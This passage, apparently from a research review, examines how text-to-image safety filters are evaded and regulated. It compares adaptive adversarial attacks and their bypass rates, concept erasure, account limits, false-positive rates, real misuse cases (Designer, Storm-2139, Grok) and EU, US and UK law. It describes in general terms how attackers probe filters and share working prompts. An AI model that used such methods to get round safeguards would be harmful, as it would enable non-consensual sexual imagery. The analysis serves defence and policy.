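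Evading GuardT2I conflicts with generating the intended picture because GuardT2I translates the same embedding that steers the generator. To change the translation, the attacker has to change the picture too. Filters that process only the words don't create this conflict, since an attacker can change the words and keep the embedding.

The next table compares fixed attacks with adapted ones and includes three studies from 2025 and 2026. The figures for the first three filters are bypass rates. For GuardT2I, they are the share of prompts that produced an unsafe picture. For AEIOU, the first figure is the share of MMA-Diffusion's published strings that the filter missed, and the second is the share of target prompts that produced an unsafe picture.

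| Defence | Attack | Fixed | Adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | PromptTune | 23–29% | 70–83% |
| ShieldLM, a safety language model | OptJail | 47.0% | 91.5% |
| Stable Diffusion's image checker | Mirage, with pictures as targets | 7.5% | 80.0% |
| GuardT2I | MMA-Diffusion | 10.2% | 16–24% |
| AEIOU | MMA-Diffusion | 0.1% | 31% |

A detection rate measured on old prompts therefore poorly predicts how a filter will perform once attackers know about it. GuardT2I and AEIOU held up better than the other three, but both were tested against attackers who had access to their inner workings and used meaningless strings. Neither was tested against an adaptive attacker who rewords requests in ordinary language, which a filter for disguised prompts is least suited to stop.

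Wang and colleagues report that the adapted attack on AEIOU needed nearly 50 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with under 10 for the original. Most home computers don't have that much, but anyone can rent a larger machine.

### Removing the concept from the model

Instead of filtering requests, developers can change the model so that it no longer draws a forbidden subject, but adversarial prompts can usually still produce it. Yang and colleagues tested a version of Stable Diffusion that had been retrained with a method called ESD to remove nudity. SneakyPrompt's prompts still produced unsafe pictures 28.57% of the time and Ring-A-Bell's 98.60% of the time, and the average over five sets of prompts was 61.86%. Wang and colleagues found much lower rates for ESD, 7% for SneakyPrompt and 13% for MMA-Diffusion, so its effect depends strongly on the prompts and the test. Both groups warn that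 removing a concept can degrade ordinary pictures, although in Yang and colleagues' comparison ESD's pictures scored slightly better on FID, a measure of image quality, than those made with GuardT2I. A hosted service controls both the model and the filters, so it can use both defences. When Wang and colleagues combined ESD with AEIOU, neither adapted attack produced an unsafe picture for any of 100 targets.

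### Limits on accounts

Besides filtering individual requests, an operator can monitor and restrict the accounts that send them. It can count refusals, look for signs of probing, give less information with each refusal, and suspend accounts. These measures work against trial-and-error attacks because such attacks inevitably trigger refusals.

The number of queries an attack needs gives a rough idea of how well a limit on refusals would work. SneakyPrompt averaged 24.49 queries per prompt on DALL·E 2. If each query had an independent chance of success of about 4%, and every failure were a refusal, an account closed after five refusals would succeed with 19% of its targets, and one closed after ten would succeed with 34%. A limit would have less effect in practice, because some failed queries return a harmless picture and attackers can open new accounts. Mirage needed only two to four queries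 against most checkers, so a limit of five would hardly affect it.

Someone who prepares prompts offline sends few requests and gets few refusals. GPT-image-2 returned a picture for 93.33% of the prompts that Li and colleagues had built without querying it. At that rate, ten such prompts would lead to fewer than one refusal on average. Yang and colleagues, who developed SneakyPrompt, point out that someone who reuses another person's working prompt also avoids repeated queries, and with them both detection and the cost.

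Operators could also look for the pattern that probing leaves. SneakyPrompt repeatedly sends the same sentence with one or two words changed, which produces runs of near-identical prompts after a refusal. Honest users produce such runs too, when they rephrase a request that the service wrongly blocked. A limit on refusals can also catch honest users, though a high limit catches far fewer. If a filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests at random, about 8% of users who make 100 harmless requests will have three or more refusals, but fewer than one in ten million will have ten or more.

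A less informative refusal deprives attacks such as OptJail of feedback, but some services still explain their refusals in some detail. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes a GPT-image-2 error message showing that the system blocked the output and categorised it as sexual. Delaying refusals, as Villa and colleagues propose, would be pointless if the message reveals which stage of filtering blocked the request.

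The developer who posted the message wanted more help from OpenAI, complaining that the programming interface refused requests that always succeeded in ChatGPT. One complaint doesn't show how often this happens, but it illustrates how secrecy can hurt honest developers, who would have even less idea what to change without the stage and category.

### False alarms, delay and uneven refusals

Small error rates affect many people on a large service. Villa and colleagues cite an estimate of 34 million AI-generated pictures a day. If each came from a separate harmless request, a false-positive rate of 1% would block 340,000 requests a day. That estimate is dated, as OpenAI alone now reports 4 billion pictures a week, or about 571 million a day. Under the same assumption, a 1% rate would block about 5.7 million requests a day.

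Most blocked requests may be harmless, as in the test on descriptions of characters. If one request in 100 is forbidden, 10,000 requests include 100 forbidden ones. A service using GuardT2I, with the error rates from Wang and colleagues' test, would catch 71 of those and block 771 harmless requests, so only about one blocked request in twelve would be forbidden.

Each additional filter can block more harmless requests. If three filters each wrongly block 1% of harmless requests and their errors are independent, together they block 2.97%. If their errors overlap more, the total is lower, but the second and third filters probably also catch fewer extra attacks.

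The delay a filter adds depends on its design, and measurements of the same filter differ between tests. The four commercial tools in Wang and colleagues' test took between 0.1 and 1.3 seconds. GuardT2I took 352 milliseconds in that test and 59 milliseconds in its developers' own, and the gap for Latent Guard was larger. A service can hide such delays by starting to generate the image while the filter runs, though this wastes some computing.

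An average false-positive rate can also conceal large differences between users. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 10.5% of harmless requests about medicine and 0.5% of other harmless requests, and one harmless request in 20 is about medicine. The average is 1%, but someone who makes anatomical drawings is refused 21 times as often as everyone else. A test whose harmless prompts contain no sensitive words, like Wang and colleagues', can't detect this difference.

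Published examples suggest that filter errors affect some people more than others. GuardT2I sometimes raised false alarms over rare technical terms, which would mostly affect specialists. Stable Diffusion's checker blocked harmless pictures of one politician in a swimsuit but not of another. El Khader and colleagues also warn that biased training pictures can lead a detector to miss nudity when the person is Black, although they don't measure how often this happens.

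### What OpenAI's system cards disclose

OpenAI publishes a system card with each new image model. The April 2026 card for Images 2.0 divides the safeguards into two groups. "Upstream refusals" come from classifiers that examine a request before it reaches the image model. "Downstream blocking" comes from a safety model that reasons about the request and OpenAI's policies, and examines both uploaded and generated images. OpenAI says it has retrained this safety model in response to feedback. The card for Images 2.5 describes the same safety model. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also lists a separate card for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse.

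These layers match much of what the research recommends, including a check that covers text and images together. The cards give less detail than an academic paper would, and outsiders can't repeat the tests.

In the published results for Images 2.5, the safeguards blocked 21.9% of OpenAI's hard test prompts, and 1.09% led to a violating picture that got through. If every blocked request would otherwise have produced a violation, the safeguards stopped 95.3% of violations. The same calculation gives about 99.4% for sexual prompts. Both estimates are upper limits, because some of the blocked requests might have led to harmless pictures.

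OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) gives the clearest figures on how many needless refusals a safeguard causes. OpenAI turned conversations from its testers' attacks into automated tests that counted both unsafe pictures and needless refusals. Letting the chat model refuse requests as well led to 16 fewer violations per 1,000 hostile conversations, but 85 more refusals per 1,000 legitimate requests. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many hostile requests a service receives and how serious the violations are. If only one request in 100 were hostile, the safeguard would cause more than 500 needless refusals for each violation it prevented.

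## Filter evasion in deployed products

In laboratory studies of adversarial prompts, researchers start with a filter and try to bypass it. When prohibited images appear online, outsiders often can't tell whether the generator had a filter. In three well-documented cases between 2024 and 2026, people used commercial image generators to make sexual images of others without their consent. They apparently evaded safeguards in two of the cases, but needed only a plain request in the third.

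### Taylor Swift and Microsoft Designer

In January 2024, sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X (formerly Twitter), which blocked searches for her name. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift*, the images came from the message board 4chan and a Telegram channel where people used Designer, Microsoft's free image generator, to make similar images of celebrities.

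Designer ran on DALL·E 3, and Microsoft's terms already banned using its services to generate nudity or pornography, as VentureBeat's *Microsoft adds new restrictions to Designer AI* points out. Microsoft responded by strengthening the filter on text prompts, SiliconANGLE (2024) reported, so people had evidently found a way past an existing filter. Members of the Telegram group often shared prompts, according to Neowin's *Microsoft patched the Designer AI loophole*, so they didn't each have to find a way past the filter alone.

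The change seems to have worked, at least for this group. B&T's *X-Rated AI-Generated Taylor Swift Images Force Microsoft, X Into Changes* quotes a user who complained that requests for several celebrities now produced only "generic girls". Such complaints show that the prompts in circulation at the time had stopped working, but they don't show how many other prompts would still have passed the filter.

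Whether Designer produced the pictures of Swift remains disputed. Microsoft said it had investigated and could not confirm that it did, according to DT Next's *Microsoft introduces more protections to AI tool that created Taylor Swift deepfakes*. 404 Media's reporting is good evidence of how the channel's members used Designer, but weaker evidence of where any single picture came from.

### Storm-2139 and Azure OpenAI

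Microsoft accuses a group it calls Storm-2139 of breaking into customers' accounts with AI services, including the Azure OpenAI Service, which gives customers access to OpenAI's models. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members got in with exposed customer credentials they had collected from public sources. Axios' *Microsoft identifies developers it says evaded AI guardrails* (2025) reports that the group then bypassed the safeguards and sold access to the accounts, along with instructions for making harmful content, including intimate images of celebrities. A summary by the law firm Akin, *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*, names DALL·E as the image generator involved.

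If the allegations are true, the group evaded the filters using purpose-built software and stolen customer credentials, which even a perfect prompt filter wouldn't have protected. We can therefore learn little about this case from the bypass rates of adversarial prompts.

Microsoft discovered the breach in July 2024, revoked the group's access and strengthened its security, according to teiss' *Microsoft sues cybercriminals for breaching Azure OpenAI platform*. It sued in December, and a federal court in Virginia unsealed the case in January 2025. The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI used in deepfake scheme* reports that the court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which allowed Microsoft to seize a website connected to the group. In February Microsoft named four developers in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

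Nearly everything publicly known about the scheme comes from Microsoft, the plaintiff. The early court orders let the company disrupt the group but didn't settle whether the accusations are true.

### Grok's edits of real people

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X could ask its built-in chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real people. Vergnolle (2026) describes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* how a picture and a few words were enough to produce sexualised images, including of children. Users didn't have to disguise their requests, so this wasn't filter evasion. Either no working filter covered these edits or the filter's rules allowed them.

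The company's later changes suggest that policy was at least part of the reason. Ofcom (2026), Britain's communications regulator, reports that after it contacted Grok's developer, then called xAI and now SpaceXAI, the company stopped the standalone Grok service in January from generating and displaying pictures of real people in revealing clothes, such as bikinis. SpaceXAI later blocked people with British internet addresses from viewing, generating or sharing pornography with standalone Grok's image generator. Since SpaceXAI could impose this limit in one country, it evidently chose what to allow in the others.

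X's first public response put the responsibility on users. According to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), the company warned in early January that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* cites a Reuters finding that Grok still generated sexualised pictures of people even when users said outright that the subjects hadn't consented. Such prompts are about the easiest kind for a language model to refuse, because they state the absence of consent.

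The scale is uncertain. Vergnolle writes that Grok produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The group extrapolated the figure from a sample of Grok's pictures, so "at least" is too strong.

By October 2026, Ofcom had gathered its evidence but had not yet reached a view on whether X had met its legal duties. The European Commission's investigation was still under way in December, according to Vergnolle.

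### What filters achieve in a closed product

The main argument for filters is that they make misuse take more work, and many people give up. Suppose 1,000 people want a forbidden picture and each will try five times. Without a filter, all of them get it. If a filter has a 99% chance of stopping each attempt, independently of the others, about 49 of them get it.

Grok shows what can happen when people can get such pictures with a plain request, instead of having to trade prompts in a private channel as they did with Designer. The comparison isn't clean, because Grok was part of a social network, where users already had photographs to edit and an audience for the results.

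An operator can also fix a hosted product for everyone at once. Microsoft changed Designer within about a week after the Swift images spread, and users couldn't keep the old version. The developer of a downloadable model can publish a safer version, but can't recall the copies people already have.

The third argument is that a hosted service has accounts it can suspend and logs it can search. The two Microsoft cases only partly support this. Storm-2139 used the accounts of paying customers, so suspending an account would have cut off a victim as well as the scheme's users. In the Swift case, Microsoft couldn't confirm whether the pictures came from its service. Logs help most when the account holder is the one misusing the account and the company can match a picture to a request.

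Critics of filters can point out that only one person has to find a working prompt, because others can copy it. Suppose one of the 49 people in the example posts a prompt that works 70% of the time. If everyone else copies it, about 700 of the 1,000 get the picture on their first try. Once the operator blocks that prompt, the number falls back to about 49. The filter's benefit therefore depends heavily on how quickly the operator learns of shared prompts.

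Microsoft changed Designer after journalists wrote about the Telegram channel. Its own monitoring may have already found the prompts, but if an operator waits for press reports, a private group can keep using its prompts for as long as it stays secret. Joining or watching such groups, and rewarding people who report working prompts, would shorten the delay.

After developers patch a prompt filter, the model can still generate the prohibited image. The next prompt that gets past the filter will produce it again, unless an image checker catches it or the developers manage to remove the subject from the model.

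The remaining objection is secrecy. Microsoft didn't have to publish how Designer's filter had failed or how often the repaired version failed, so the public evidence that the repair worked consists of complaints from people who were misusing the tool. Operators have a reason to keep the details from attackers, but the Mirage attack on hidden image checkers showed that secrecy offers limited protection. Operators could publish error rates, including how often their filters block harmless requests, without publishing the rules or thresholds.

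These objections are serious for a company that relies only on a prompt filter, but they don't justify running a service without one. Without a filter, everyone who now copies a shared prompt could type the plain request instead.

### Do open models make hosted filters pointless?

Anyone with a suitable computer can run an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, and remove its filters. If such models can generate the same images as a hosted service, a filter on that service may only lead people to use an open-weight model instead.

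The three cases count against this. Stable Diffusion was already free to download, yet users of the Telegram channel worked to get past Designer's filter, and Storm-2139 found buyers for stolen access to hosted models. These users and buyers may have preferred hosted products because the pictures were better or because there was nothing to install. The Grok edits needed no skill, and many of the people who made them would probably not have set up their own model, though nobody has measured how many would have.

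The objection is stronger for determined, skilled users, because a hosted filter hardly affects someone who already runs an unfiltered model. Hosted filters also become less effective as others package open models in apps that anyone can use, since a refusal from a hosted service is a minor inconvenience for someone with such an app. Deepfake pornography apps have had hundreds of millions of downloads worldwide, according to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).

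Most people get their apps through a few large companies, and regulators can act on those companies. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the European Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep "nudification" apps, which make people in photographs appear undressed, from spreading through their services. The Commission asked on the day the EU's ban on AI systems that make non-consensual nudes began to apply. Filters on hosted services and controls on app stores cover different routes to the same picture, so a gap in one is a poor reason to abandon the other.

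### The EU ban since December 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, to prohibit AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material and those that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and the ban has applied since 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

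A provider may not put a system on the EU market if making such material is its purpose. A general image generator falls under the ban only if both of these conditions hold:

- The forbidden output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent that output reliably, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and to correct misuse that the provider observes or learns of from reports.

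One successful adversarial prompt therefore doesn't by itself put a provider in breach. The preamble, which guides courts' reading of the law, lists possible safeguards such as prompt guardrails, content filters, refusal training and abuse detection. These are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The assessment must cover foreseeable ways of circumventing them, and rewording a prompt is hardly a technical modification. After years of published attacks, a provider would struggle to argue that such rewording was unforeseeable.

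"Reproducible" is harder to apply because the regulation sets no threshold. About 70% of SneakyPrompt's successful prompts passed Stable Diffusion's checker again when attackers reused them, which most people would call reproducible. It is unclear whether a prompt that yields one forbidden picture in 1,000 tries also qualifies.

Once a provider learns that people are circumventing its filter, it must take corrective measures that are reasonable for the system. The preamble takes into account how the provider released the system, including as open source. A hosted service can change its filter for everyone, so a regulator can expect more of it than of a developer whose model is already on thousands of private computers. The developer's obligations are less clear when a user can disable an open model's checker by editing a few lines of code. Whether the developer's safeguards were adequate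 could depend on whether that edit counts as a "significant technical modification".

The ban also applies to deployers, but only when they use a system to make the forbidden material on purpose. This covers deliberately circumventing a filter but not accidental output. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so a private individual who gets past a filter is mainly a matter for criminal law.

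For adults, the ban is narrower than the Grok scandal might suggest, covering only exposed intimate parts and sexually explicit activity. The preamble excludes partially nude pictures that show neither, so editing a woman's photograph to put her in a bikini would usually fall outside the ban. SpaceXAI's own restrictions have covered such edits since January 2026.

National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the ban, and people can complain to them or go to court. The Brussels Times reports a maximum fine of €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

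In April 2026, while lawmakers were still working on the text, the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch published a policy brief, *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026). Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann supported a ban but wanted it to spare legitimate uses and limit liability carefully. The test of reasonable safeguards partly meets both aims. Its weakness is that regulators will need evidence about filters that companies keep secret. The word "demonstrably" helps, because a provider that has never measured its bypass rate will find it hard to demonstrate that its safeguards are reasonable.

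X also has duties under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new ban or better enforcement of the Act. The ban and the Act overlap for Grok on X, but the Act's duties for large platforms don't apply to a small standalone generator.

### American and British law

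The TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025, is the main American federal law on these images. It criminalizes knowingly publishing intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this removal requirement.

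The act applies to the platform where an image appears, which was X for Grok's public replies. It doesn't require the image generator's provider to repair a filter that someone has bypassed. The rules for child sexual abuse material are stricter. Federal criminal law covers realistic computer-generated images, and online services must report apparent cases they become aware of, although they don't have to search for them.

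Under American law, a provider can also sue people who bypass its safeguards. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* against Storm-2139 relies on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, and on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), part of which bans circumventing technical protections for copyrighted works. It also cites the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law.

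In the United Kingdom, the Online Safety Act requires services where users share content to assess the risk of illegal material, reduce that risk, and take the material down when they learn of it. These duties have applied since March 2025 and make a provider like X responsible for more than its filter. Ofcom has been examining how X assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users could report it, and how X decided what to do about the reports. If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe X breached the Act, it will issue a provisional decision, and X can respond before the final one. The maximum fine is 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater.

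The act has a gap for images that are generated but not shared. Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images within the standalone Grok service because of how the act covers chatbots. SpaceXAI restricted that service after Ofcom approached it, but Ofcom has not claimed the power to fine the company for images that users make there and never share.

Ofcom is also changing its codes of practice to recommend hash matching, which makes a digital fingerprint of a known intimate image and checks new uploads against it. Digital Watch's *UK regulator updates online safety guidance on AI-generated intimate imagery* gave autumn 2026 as the expected date, subject to parliamentary approval. In September Ofcom warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against such images. Hash matching can stop a picture from spreading after a victim reports it, but it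 can't recognize a new picture that has just got past a generator's filter, because nobody has fingerprinted it yet.

Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has made it an offence in England and Wales to create or request a fake intimate image of an adult without consent. A user who writes an adversarial prompt to get such an image can commit this offence regardless of how effective the provider's filter was.

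### Legal protection for outside testers

The most direct way to test a filter is to try to generate the images it should block, but generating some of those images is a crime. Researchers often avoid this problem by choosing harmless or fictional subjects. Yang and colleagues used a filter for cats and dogs, and the MMA-Diffusion study used pictures of synthetic people. The EU's ban on intimate images protects only identifiable people, so it doesn't cover a synthetic person who resembles nobody real. But a filter may treat a real celebrity differently from an invented face, and a test on cats doesn't show how well a service blocks child abuse material.

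The EU regulation's ban on child sexual abuse material doesn't apply where national law recognizes a "without right" defence, meaning that the person had a legitimate reason to handle the material. One example the European Union gives is red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, when it is done to assess compliance with the ban. Because the defence depends on national law, a tester may be protected in one member state but not in another. The regulation has no matching exception for intimate images of adults, but testers can avoid that problem by working with people who have given explicit consent.

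In the United States, federal law on child sexual abuse material has no general exception for researchers. Tests that don't involve such material carry legal risk under the laws that Microsoft used against Storm-2139. A researcher who sends prompts from their own account is in a very different legal position from someone who sells access to stolen accounts, but a company could still argue that the researcher broke its terms of access by evading its filter.

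Since 2022, Department of Justice policy has been that prosecutors should not bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing. It's also uncertain whether bypassing an image generator's filter counts as security research, since the flaw is in what the product will draw rather than in who can access it.

In October 2024, the Librarian of Congress declined researchers' request for a DMCA exemption covering tests of AI systems for bias and harmful output. The Copyright Office had accepted that the research was important, but concluded that the obstacles came mainly from companies' control of their own platforms. If that is right, an exemption wouldn't have helped much, because a company could still close the account of anyone who triggered too many refusals.

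In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let approved AI developers and child protection organisations test whether models can produce child abuse images. Such a scheme protects approved organisations, so an academic who wants to measure a hosted service's bypass rate without the provider's cooperation would need approval first.

Outside testers therefore depend largely on the company, which can give them written permission to test, exempt their accounts from automatic suspension, promise not to sue over work done in good faith, and answer their reports. OpenAI answered reports from Villa and colleagues but not from SneakyPrompt's developers. A company cannot authorise testers to make child abuse images, because only a change in the law can do that.
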